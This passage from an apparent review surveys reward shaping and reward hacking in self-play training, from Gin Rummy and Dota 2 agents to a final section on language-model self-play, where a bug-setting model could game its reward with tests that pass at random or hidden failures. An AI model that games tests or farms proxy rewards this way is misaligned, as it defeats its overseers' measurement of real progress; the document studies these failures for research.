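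A designer who knows how large the angle between the rewards could be can stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues stop when the gain in proxy reward, relative to the change in behaviour, drops below a threshold that depends on this angle. This rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. In the example above with a bonus of 0.5, the rule would stop training at 67% attacking, although further training would have raised this to 100%. It has to stop there because further training would lower some other true reward at the same angle.

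*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews related research and groups this work with other proposals for limiting how strongly an agent optimises a flawed objective. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) instead limits the agent's behaviour. He defines reward hacking as pursuing a proxy in a way that takes an agent outside a given range of behaviours and makes it worse at the true objective. This fits the weaker correlations that Pan and colleagues found in trained agents. Laidlaw's method rewards the agent for the proxy while keeping it close to a reference behaviour, and he reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic tasks. In self-play, such a limit could also prevent an agent from discovering strategies much better than the reference.

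The 2026 language-model studies described earlier don't settle whether more capable agents are more at risk. Unlike Pan and colleagues, neither Forbes and colleagues nor *Coverage, Not Targeting* varied the agent's capability.

### Opponents that adapt

In self-play, the cost of farming depends on an opponent that is also learning. Suppose the agent farms on every turn, and on each turn the opponent wins with probability p. If the opponent wins, the agent gets −1 and the game ends. Otherwise, the agent collects a bonus c and the game continues. Farming is then worth

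[(1 − p)c − p]/[1 − γ(1 − p)].

With c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

| Opponent's chance of winning on each turn | Value of farming |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.49 |
| 2% | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.52 |

An opponent that wins on 2% of turns is enough to make farming unprofitable, and a fixed opponent would keep attacking at the same rate. But a copy of the agent attacks less as both learn to farm. This makes farming more valuable, so both farm even more, which can lead to the mutual farming described earlier.

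Training can also move away from farming if one copy discovers an attack that beats a farming player, but the copies try such attacks less often as they farm more. If the bonus is large enough to make mutual farming an equilibrium, a copy that discovers the attack can't increase its return by using it. Keeping a pool of earlier copies can help if some predate the farming and still attack.

Sometimes the opponent has no effective way to respond. Pan and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which the hiding agents learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Self-play doesn't guarantee that an opponent will learn to punish farming in an ordinary game either, as the Gin Rummy agent in the next section shows.

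## Controlled comparisons of rewards in self-play

The most direct way to find out what a shaping term does is to train agents with and without it, keep everything else the same, and compare them. In self-play, however, changing the reward also changes the opponents, because an agent that earns a bonus for damage trains against copies that seek damage too. Win rates in self-play don't show which agent is better, so agents trained with different rewards have to play each other or a common opponent that took part in neither training run.

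### Gin Rummy

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, used an outside player to compare more than a hundred training runs. In Gin Rummy, each player holds ten cards and tries to group them into runs of one suit and sets of one rank. The leftover cards are *deadwood*. A player with ten or fewer points of deadwood can *knock*, which ends the game and usually scores the difference between the two players' deadwood. A player with no deadwood can declare *gin*, which earns a bonus but takes longer to reach.

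A trained agent beat a random player in over 99% of games and tied with copies of itself, so neither test could be used to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Kelidari and colleagues therefore wrote a rule-based expert that computes the exact best arrangement of any hand and knocks at the first opportunity. The expert beat every agent they trained in 70% to 99% of games. No agent trained against it, but they used it to choose which saved version of an agent to report, which makes the reported scores slightly too high. Since the expert doesn't play perfectly, a win rate against it doesn't measure exploitability.

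The clearest failure came from a reward that scored each move by how well it agreed with an evaluator over the next few moves. When the evaluator looked two moves ahead, the agent never learned to play. When it looked five moves ahead, the agent stopped improving after about 500,000 steps and collected immediate points instead of winning. It kept doing this even though its training opponents changed from random players to earlier versions of itself, then to a mix that included the current version. Kelidari and colleagues don't establish whether collecting immediate points was the best policy under that reward or whether training got stuck before finding a better one.

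They also varied the rewards for the two ways of winning. Against a random player, an agent with a higher reward for gin declared gin in 22% of games, while an agent with a higher reward for knocking knocked in 97%. Both won more than 98% of their games. Against the expert, the gin rate stayed below 1% under every reward they tried, including one that was three times as high for gin as for a knock. They conclude that a shaped reward can set an agent's style of play but can't make it adopt a habit that loses games.

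The exact condition derived earlier shows why tripling the reward for gin might have no effect against a strong player. Kelidari and colleagues tested a version of their expert that waits for gin instead of knocking. The normal expert beat a random player in 99.5% of games and their self-play champion, the strongest earlier agent, in 70%. The waiting version declared gin in 96% of games against a random player but won only 15% against the champion. Suppose a knock is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the waiting version wins only by gin. The average rewards are then as follows.

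| Opponent | Knock early | Hold out, gin worth 1 | Hold out, gin worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.84 |
| Self-play champion | 0.40 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

When the reward for gin is three times the reward for a knock, holding out for gin is a much better strategy than knocking against a random player, but a much worse one against the champion. The reward for gin would have to be more than eight times the reward for a knock before holding out became the better strategy against the champion. Whether this bonus changes the best response therefore depends on the opponent. In self-play, opponents improve along with the agent, so a bonus that is harmful early in training can become harmless later.

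The low gin rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though. An agent can declare gin only in games that it wins, and even the best agent won only about a third of its games against the expert. The expert also tends to end games before a gin hand is complete. An agent that held out for gin and lost would therefore also have a low gin rate, so its win rate against the expert would be more informative.

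Kelidari and colleagues also used a small bonus for reducing deadwood. They state that it isn't the difference of a potential, so any shift it causes is a real change of objective. If such a bonus rewards reductions but doesn't penalize increases, an agent can break up one set and earn the bonus again by building another, though an opponent who knocks early leaves little time for this.

Their best recipe combined this bonus with a higher reward for knocking, a more cautious learning algorithm, gradually tougher opponents and a head start from earlier agents. The resulting agent won 34.2% (±2.1 percentage points) of 2,000 games against the expert, compared with about 30% for the old champion. This improvement is small and uncertain. The margin of error covers luck in the games but not variation between training runs, and the champion's figure comes from only 400 to 600 games and is uncertain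 by about 4 points. The new agent also won just 51.4% of its games against the champion.

The best recipe in the study included the deadwood bonus, which doesn't telescope, but it also changed several other things, so its result doesn't show whether the bonus helped. Changing only the learning algorithm raised the win rate against the expert from 15.0% to 22.5%, a larger gain than the whole recipe made over the old champion.

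### Generals.io with a potential

Kelidari and colleagues did not test a telescoping version of their deadwood bonus, but two studies in Generals.io compared agents trained with a telescoping term to agents trained without shaping. The optimal policy is the same with or without the term, so any difference between the agents must come from how they learned.

The potential in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* uses the logarithms of the ratios between the two players' land, armies and castles, so having twice the opponent's army and having half of it give values equally far from zero. The weights are 0.3 for land, 0.3 for armies and 0.4 for castles. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its 2,000 games against the unshaped one, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. As in Gin Rummy, that margin doesn't account for variation between training runs.

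The advantage was much smaller against a third agent, which had only learned to imitate human players. The shaped agent won 73.6% of those games and the unshaped one 68.8%. This is a gap of about 40 Elo points, which predicts that the shaped agent would win only 56% of games in direct play. It did much better than that, probably because its patient style worked well against the unshaped agent's constant attacks. The measured difference between two rewards can thus be large or small depending on the opponent.

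In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, his own account of the project, Straka (2026) adds that different weights in the potential produced agents with visibly different playing styles. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army, and another went for castles. All of them comfortably beat the unshaped agent. The shaping reward from each potential telescopes, so the optimal policies were the same in every run. The agents differed because training stopped long before any of them reached an optimal policy. A change in playing style is therefore poor evidence that a reward has changed the optimal policy.

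The later study by Straka and colleagues repeated the comparison with more controls. They trained four pairs of agents on an 18-by-18 map, with one agent in each pair receiving shaping rewards. Both agents in a pair used the same seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The potential included only armies and land. Each part reached its maximum of 0.3 once the agent had 1.6 times the opponent's army or 1.3 times the opponent's land, so extending the lead further earned nothing. Rewards were not discounted and finished games had a potential of zero, so the shaping terms cancelled exactly. A player with the maximum potential had collected 0.6 in shaping rewards, and winning from there added 0.4, for the usual total of 1.

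The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 training iterations, but they were ahead in all four pairs between 2,500 and 6,000 iterations. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 iterations, they led by an average of 150 Elo points and won 75% of their direct games. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to 90 points, and they won 65%.

The 90-point average lead comes from four pairs with widely varying results. The shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in two pairs, and the agents were level in the other two, at +2 and −1. With so few results and so much variation, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −80 to +270 points. Longer training would be needed to tell whether the unshaped agents were catching up at different speeds or some had permanently settled into a worse style of play.

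The agent that beat the best human players trained on wins and losses alone, for roughly ten times as many frames of play as the agents in this comparison. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to narrow further at that scale, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long, so it is unknown whether shaping would have helped or hurt the final agent. Straka attributes the change since 2025 to a faster simulator. The earlier agent learned from about 143 million samples of play, and the later one trained for 260 billion time steps.

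The two accounts of the later project differ on the effect of shaping. In Straka's account, the shaped agent improved more slowly at first, then got worse and became unstable. He suggests that any shaping not fully aligned with winning biases the agent towards worse play. The paper also reports a slow start, but then a clear lead for the shaped agent. Its result is better documented, with four seeds per reward and a published formula. If the shaping Straka describes also telescoped, the decline can't have come from a change in the optimum. A mistake such as a nonzero potential in finished games could have changed the optimum, but ordinary instability could also have caused the decline without changing it.

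### Phasing out the dense reward

A designer who doesn't trust a dense reward can remove it before training ends. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies that competed at sumo, penalty kicks and races to a goal. An untrained humanoid can't walk, so it almost never wins anything. At each step t, the agents received

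αₜ × (dense reward) + (1 − αₜ) × (win reward, on the last step only).

The weight αₜ fell linearly to zero, and the dense reward was active for only about 10% to 15% of training. It rewarded basic skills such as standing up and moving towards the goal, and penalised effort and hard impacts. Tackling, ducking and fooling the opponent earned nothing directly, because Bansal and colleagues wanted the agents to learn such skills from competition.

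The dense reward doesn't have to telescope for this method to work. In these contests, the winner usually got +1,000 and the loser −1,000. Suppose a policy that farms the dense reward collects 1,000 more of it per game than a policy that wins, but always loses. Farming is then better as long as

αₜ × 1,000 > (1 − αₜ) × 2,000,

which means αₜ above two-thirds. If αₜ starts at 1, winning becomes the better policy a third of the way through the phase-out, within the first 5% of training. The agent has the remaining 95% to unlearn its early habits. It may still fail to do so if those habits leave it with almost no wins to learn from.

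Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without phasing out the dense reward, and report that this affected the behaviours they learned. A shift in the optimum could explain the change, but the Generals.io runs show that behaviour can also change when the optimum stays the same. The later *CompetEvo* (2024), which evolves the bodies of simulated fighters, also phases out the dense reward, reducing its weight linearly to zero by a preset generation. After that, only the result of the fight counts.

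Phasing out the dense reward doesn't help if the final reward contains its own bonuses. In the penalty game, a goalkeeper got 1,000 for a save, another 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic. Suppose one style of play saves 60% of shots and earns both bonuses each time, while another saves 80% and earns neither. With −1,000 for every goal conceded, the first averages 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 800 and the second 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600, so the first earns more reward even though it concedes twice as many goals.

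### Racing with and without an opponent

Most of these comparisons change the reward but always train the agent against an opponent. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) varied both the reward and whether there was an opponent. They trained simulated racing drones with a dense or a sparse reward, alone or against a competitor, and then flew real drones with the resulting policies. The dense reward gave credit for every reduction in the distance to the next gate. The sparse reward gave 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small deductions for crashes and abrupt turns. The sparse reward was therefore not purely terminal, but it arrived much less often than the dense one.

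Pasumarti and colleagues report that training with a sparse reward against a competitor outperformed the usual method of training a drone alone with a reward for progress, especially on tracks with obstacles. They argue that rewarding progress discourages the detours a drone needs to make to avoid obstacles. The policies trained against a competitor also transferred more reliably to real drones.

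However, without discounting, the dense reward telescopes between two gates. A drone that backs off by two metres loses 2 and regains it when it returns, so a necessary detour lowers the total only through the delay it causes. But the obstacles forced the drones to fly away from a gate before they could reach it, and a drone that has never found the way round receives only the loss. This supports another explanation from Pasumarti and colleagues, that dense rewards restrict what an agent explores. The objectives also differ, because the progress term doesn't reward a drone for blocking a rival.

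To the dense reward with a competitor, they added an overtaking term that rewarded changes in the drone's lead. The term has the form of a potential difference, but it applied only while the rival was between 5 metres behind and 10 metres ahead. A drone that dropped just out of this range was not penalised for the step out, but it was rewarded for the step back in. The term therefore doesn't telescope, although the net reward from each round trip is limited to the distance gained in a single time step and is probably too small to matter. Giving the lead a fixed value beyond the two limits, as Straka and colleagues did with armies and land, would have removed the loophole.

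The choice of which agent to test can also favour a shaped reward. When two drones learned together, Pasumarti and colleagues kept the one that had collected more total reward in training. With the dense reward, this selects the drone that collected more shaped reward, and that drone may not be the better racer.

### Two student projects

Two projects from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning suggest opposite conclusions, and both are weaker evidence than the studies above. Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony* describes a 20-turn wargame with an attacking and a defending side. Each side trained first against a rule-based opponent and then against frozen earlier versions of the other side. With the game's own scoring, later versions steadily beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto then tried a heavier penalty for bad outcomes and a penalty for taking actions, neither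 of which was potential-based. The agents became passive and let many games run out of time.

A heavier penalty for losing can make passivity the better policy. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a game that runs out of time 0. An attack that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent should attack. If a loss is worth −2 instead, the same attack is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the agent should wait. Attacking is now worthwhile only if it wins more than two-thirds of the time. When neither side has an attack that good, both prefer to let time run out.

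Wang and Soatto's results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The shaped agents failed the project's stability check, which required later versions to beat earlier ones reliably, so the project contains no proper comparison of strategies under different rewards. Training with an earlier version of the method had also collapsed partway through, so the passive play may partly reflect unstable learning.

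The other project used Quarto, a board game in which each player chooses the piece the opponent must place next. After self-play, an agent with dense rewards won 98.6% of its test games, while an agent trained on results alone won 27.7%. The write-up doesn't make clear who the opponents were in these games. If each agent faced copies from its own training, the two percentages aren't comparable measures of strength. In a separate experiment with random opponents, the figures were 78.6% and 50.3%. The dense version also rewarded a win with 10 instead of 1, and the students had chosen its bonuses to maximise the win rate.

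The agent over-optimised an earlier set of bonuses in the same project. It got a reward of 6 for creating a threat and 7 for blocking one, so two blocks were worth more than a win. Its win rate peaked at around 75% and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. The games got longer because the agent created and blocked threats when it could have won. The students reduced both bonuses to 2 and added a penalty for every turn.

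### A changed optimum or a different path

When an agent trained with a bonus loses to one trained without it, the bonus may have made a worse policy optimal, or it may have changed only which policy training reached. Shaping made a large difference in Generals.io even though it could not have changed the optimal policy there, so a similar gap in another game does not prove that a bonus changed the optimal policy.

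Longer training only partly helps to show whether a shaping reward changed the optimal policy. If the gap between agents trained with different rewards closes, as it did in two of the four Generals.io pairs, this suggests that one reward only sped up early learning. A gap that remains could mean that the optimal policy changed or that an agent is stuck at a suboptimal one.

A third group of agents, which none of the studies included, would help to separate the explanations. In Gin Rummy, one group could train on the result alone, another with a bonus for reducing deadwood, and the third with a potential-based term that rewards every decrease in deadwood and penalizes every increase. The last two would get similar guidance early on, but only the bonus could change the optimal policy. A lasting difference between them would therefore suggest that the part of the bonus that doesn't cancel was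 responsible.

Another approach is to add the bonus to an agent that already wins. If the agent then switches to a policy that earns more shaped reward but wins less often, the cause can't be that it never learned to win. Bansal and colleagues do the opposite, starting with the dense reward and phasing it out in favor of the win reward. An agent that does better after this change may have improved because the dense reward was a bad incentive, or because it had more training.

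This test needs a control group that continues training on the game result alone, because agents can get worse without any change in reward. In nine of the Gin Rummy runs, the best saved version beat the last one by 2.5 percentage points on average. Both groups would also need the same opponents, since an agent's own copies would start farming the shaping reward too.

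## What large self-play systems did with dense rewards

The largest self-play systems rarely had a control run trained with a different reward. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and a run of that size costs too much to repeat for every candidate reward. Such systems show which rewards strong teams chose and how well the resulting agents played, but seldom how a different reward would have changed the results.

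### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward that OpenAI Five trained on. The developers wrote it at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later.

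| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower, by tier from 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Whole team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled soldiers | 4 | Whole team |
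| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Whole team |
| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Own death | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit (the killing blow on a soldier) | −0.16 | One hero |
| Deny (killing a friendly unit before the enemy can) | 0.15 | One hero |
| Each point of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | One hero |
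| Each unit of gold spent on items without the courier | 0.0006 | One hero |
| Change in own health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | One hero |
| Change in own mana, the energy for spells | 0.75 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | One hero |

Kills and last hits have negative reward entries because they also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. A last hit still earns about 0.4 in total. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward arrives gradually as the building loses health, and the rest arrives when it is destroyed.

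The program then subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, the zero-sum correction described earlier. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the last minutes produce far more gold and kills than the first, and without the scaling the agent would learn mostly from the end. The nominal reward for a barracks is 6, more than the 5 for winning, but the scaling reduces this to about 2.2 after 20 minutes and 0.8 after 40.

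A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, controls how much heroes share. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose a hero can take 100 gold, worth 0.6, or leave it to a teammate who would get 150, worth 0.9. Taking the gold earns the hero 0.6(1 − τ) + 0.12τ, and leaving it earns 0.18τ, so the hero should leave it only if τ is above about 0.91. OpenAI Five started with τ = 0.3 and ended with τ = 1, where all five heroes receive the same reward. In small test runs, agents with no sharing learned fastest at first, but agents with τ = 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues think that low values help early on because each hero gets a clearer signal about its own actions.

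### Where the cancellation fails

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees "do not apply here". The clearest reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold. A hero that earns 100 gold, loses it and earns it again collects a total reward of 1.2 but ends up with only 100 gold. A bonus given only for gains in land has the same flaw. Heroes also never lose the reward for experience.

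The health reward is much closer to a potential-based reward. If x is the fraction of health a hero has left, the potential is x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴, which is 0 for a dead hero, about 1.44 at half health and 2 at full health. Dropping from full to half health gives a reward of about −0.56, and healing back to full gives +0.56. Scaling by game time keeps these rewards from cancelling exactly. If the hero loses the health at minute 10 and heals at minute 11, the scaled rewards are about −0.338 and +0.321, a net loss of 0.017. The fixes described earlier, such as putting the time factor inside the potential, would make them cancel.

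Agents have little opportunity to farm rewards from buildings because each building can be destroyed only once. But the team keeps these rewards when the game ends, so winning after destroying every barracks earns more reward than winning by attacking the ancient directly.

These rewards could make it better to delay a win. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon, the length of a time step divided by 1 − γ. If the horizon is H minutes, delaying a reward of 5 loses about 5/H per minute. Suppose a team is one blow from winning, and each hero could instead stay in the field and earn 300 gold a minute more than the average enemy. Before scaling, that extra gold is worth a reward of 1.8 a minute.

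| Minute of the game | Value of waiting, per minute | Cost of waiting, 3-minute horizon | Cost of waiting, 14-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 1.67 | 0.36 |

With a 3-minute horizon, the team should win at once in both cases. With the 14-minute horizon that OpenAI Five reached by the end of training, it should wait until about minute 32 to win. The scaling by game time limits this delay, since without it the team should wait forever.

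This calculation ignores the risk that the enemy recovers, and OpenAI Five's results don't suggest that it stalled. It beat OG, the reigning world champions, in games of 38 and 21 minutes, and it applied pressure when it was well ahead. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons extended beyond 3 minutes, to as long as 12, and its win rate rose. In theory, a longer horizon increases the incentive to farm, but the benefit of planning further ahead was evidently larger here.

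### Signs that reward and winning had parted

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. These results show that training on a reward that doesn't telescope can still produce excellent play, but not that the reward left the optimal policy unchanged or that a different reward would have produced a weaker agent.

The closest thing to a control is a small run trained only on the game's result. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play is 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. A scripted program that beats beginners but not amateurs rates around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG rates 254. The agent in the small run played the early game poorly but learned to coordinate fights later on. It needed much more experience than an agent trained with shaped rewards to reach the same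 level.

That run also used a horizon of one hour instead of 3 minutes, so the reward was not the only difference. It shows that Dota 2 can be learned to some degree from game results alone, and that dense rewards save a lot of training. Since neither agent trained for close to ten months, it does not show which reward would have produced the stronger final agent.

During development, the heroes began to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum that gave more short-term reward but less long-term reward, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. They then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. Before scaling, the penalty was 9 for each minute in the wrong lane, nearly twice the reward for winning. In a later comparison, the lane assignments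 brought little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

A debugging accident gives more direct evidence. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement. This is plausible, because winning 55% of games instead of 50% raises the expected reward for the result by only 0.5, given that the winner gets 5 and the loser −5 after the subtraction. Earning 83 less gold early in the game would cancel that gain. Changing the same parameters in other random directions always made the agent worse, and nobody knows why setting them to zero helped.

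An agent's performance can fall for reasons other than optimising the wrong reward. When OpenAI repeated the training from scratch, one item, the Divine Rapier, caused the agents' rating to drop. Their shaped reward dropped too, which rules out over-optimisation in the sense used here. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to predict, because it falls to the ground when its owner dies and an enemy can pick it up.

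### Selecting rewards by wins

OpenAI's developers set the size of each reward by hand, whereas DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents adjusted the sizes during training, and the adjustments made by winning agents survived. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how these agents were trained to play in teams of two in the video game Quake III Arena. The team that brings home more enemy flags in five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base.

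The game's own points would be a risky reward. A player gets 6 for capturing a flag, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries the flag, and 1 for tagging any other opponent, picking up a flag, or returning one. Seven ordinary tags therefore earn as much as picking up and capturing a flag, but don't add to the team's score. A player loses no points when tagged, so both teams can also gain points by tagging each other.

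Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own reward for each of 13 events, starting from random sizes. If wₚ(ρₜ) is the reward that agent p gets for the event at step t, training works on two levels:

- The *inner* level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected sum of γᵗwₚ(ρₜ).
- The *outer* level maximises the probability that the agent's team wins. From time to time, the program compares two agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. The weaker one copies the stronger one's network, rewards and training settings, and each copied value has a 5% chance of changing by 20%.

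An agent whose rewards lead it to farm tags and lose matches will thus tend to drop out, together with those rewards. The outer level also avoids discounting, since it counts the result of the whole match in full. In the inner level, with γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions per second, a reward one minute away is discounted to about 0.0001 of its value, so the inner level can guide only the next several seconds of play.

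This discount factor also weakens one of the study's comparisons. At γ = 0.99, the result of a five-minute match is discounted to almost nothing for nearly every decision in it. That could explain why agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to the sparsity of the signal. OpenAI's agent, with a horizon of an hour, did learn from results in a much longer game.

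A better comparison kept the network and the population the same and replaced the game's points with evolved rewards. When pairs of agents fetched flags on a map without opponents, the pairs with evolved rewards scored 23 per match, compared with 14 for the pairs with the game's points. This supports the evolved rewards, although fetching flags unopposed tests navigation and cooperation more than winning.

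During training, the reward for picking up a flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a flag both doubled. Selecting agents by wins therefore increased the tagging reward, which agents can farm. This may be because tagging helps agents at that skill level win. But the agents copied each other's rewards, so the final values may derive from only a few agents and partly reflect chance.

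Selecting by wins also leaves several problems in place:

- Each agent still learns to maximise its inner reward. The reward for an event is the same whether the team is ahead or behind, so it can't tell an agent to protect a lead in the last seconds.
- The selection is greedy, as Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge. It favours rewards that help soon over those that would pay off after much longer training.
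- Agents are compared only with each other. If all 30 share a weakness, none of them loses matches because of it. The estimates also come from Elo ratings, which can't represent non-transitive games.

Two professional games testers found such a shared weakness. After six hours of practice on one complex map, they consistently beat a pair of the agents by working out which routes the agents preferred and avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, as in training, the testers won only 25% of games. Selecting agents by wins had made them hard to beat in general but predictable on a map that opponents could study.

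### Rewards for following human openings

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, also rewarded its agents for following *build orders*, the sequences in which human players had constructed their buildings and units. According to Berner and colleagues, the agents also received statistics from human games as input for such decisions during training. OpenAI Five had no such reward because fixed scripts bought most of its items, with random variations during training that drew on human purchases.

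A reward for imitation doesn't telescope, because two routes to the same position can follow the human order to different degrees. Whether it changes the best policy depends on its size. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an agent that earns 0.2 in total for following the order should give up at most ten percentage points of win probability to do so.

The agent can't collect this reward repeatedly, as a hero can with gold, because a game has only one opening. The reward limits how far self-play can drift from human strategies. This can be useful because it keeps openings in training that the agents might otherwise stop practising, and an agent that receives the build order as input can learn a separate way of playing for each one. A fixed script is more restrictive, because the agent can't abandon it however much it would gain.

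### Ataraxos and learning from results

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both networks learn from the outcomes of games rather than from a reward for captured pieces weighted by rank, which would have been easy to add. The network that moves the pieces also predicts whether the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw, and this prediction helps to judge individual moves long before the end.

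Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the best earlier system, DeepNash, which ranked third on an online platform, according to Zhang and colleagues. The computing cost of Ataraxos was about 1/500 of DeepNash's.

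Results alone may have been enough for Ataraxos because it played so many games. It finished 163 million in a week of training, averaging nearly 1,300 moves each. Each capture-the-flag agent played about 450,000 games. OpenAI Five's training games ran at half speed, so a 45-minute game took an hour and a half. A fast simulator produces many more results to learn from, which reduces the need for a dense reward. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues fits the same pattern. As with that agent, a dense reward might still have helped Ataraxos.

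Even Ataraxos optimises more than game results. Its training adds a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness, in how it arranges the pieces, and a penalty for straying too far from random moves. Without such terms, learners in games with hidden information tend to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy is replaced by the one that beats it.

These terms change the best policy while they last. In the Build/Harass game described earlier, Build is better by 0.2 whatever the opponent does. Adding c times the entropy of the agent's choice makes it best to build with probability

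1/(1 + e^(−0.2/c)).

This is 73% at c = 0.2, 98% at c = 0.05 and over 99.99% at c = 0.02. Sokota and colleagues therefore shrink both terms during training, much as Bansal and colleagues phased out their dense reward. Shrinking them too slowly left the agent weak, while shrinking them too fast made it improve quickly at first but then lose the ability to improve and often become easy to exploit.

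Unlike a shaping reward, the penalty on moves is *myopic*, which means that it applies to the current choice and does not count towards the value of later positions. An agent therefore can't gain by steering the game towards positions where the penalty is small.

### When no one wins

Developers now also use self-play to train language models, with one copy setting tasks for another to solve. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both roles. As the setter, it plants a bug in a real software project and supplies tests that detect the bug. As the solver, it tries to repair the code and earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

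The setter's reward depends on the *solve rate* s, the share of the solver's attempts (usually eight) that succeed. The setter gets −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid bug, it gets −0.8 if all attempts fail or all succeed, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. It earns most when the task is hard but not impossible. With eight attempts, the highest reward is 0.775, when only one succeeds.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The formula 1 − 1.8s already gives −0.8 when all eight succeed, so only the case with no successes needs a correction of −1.8. The setter's expected reward is therefore

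1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This peaks at about 0.37, when p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues plot the curve and put the best solve rate at around 0.2.

They then show that a clever setter can hold the solve rate at this level without teaching the solver anything. Most simply, the setter can write a test that ignores the code and passes at random with the desired probability p. If the rules forbid random tests, the test can compute a number from the solution's text that looks random but is always the same for the same text, with an exception so that the original code passes. With p = 0.26, the solver averages about −0.48 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from its reward. If the setter can't change the tests, it can plant the random failure in the program itself and scramble the code until the solver can't find it.

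A setter with fewer options can keep adjusting the difficulty of one narrow kind of task, for example by asking for multiplications of longer and longer numbers or by chaining tasks together. If the solver succeeds at 70% of single tasks, a chain of four has a solve rate of 24%. Once the solver reaches 90%, a chain of 13 has a solve rate of 25%. The setter's reward stays near its maximum while the solver practises only this type of task.

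Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and did not encounter them in their experiments. The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on one set of real software problems and 7.8 on another. But the results were almost as good when they rewarded the setter only for valid bugs, regardless of solve rate. They suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the setter much. If so, the setter hardly optimised the risky part of its reward, and the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

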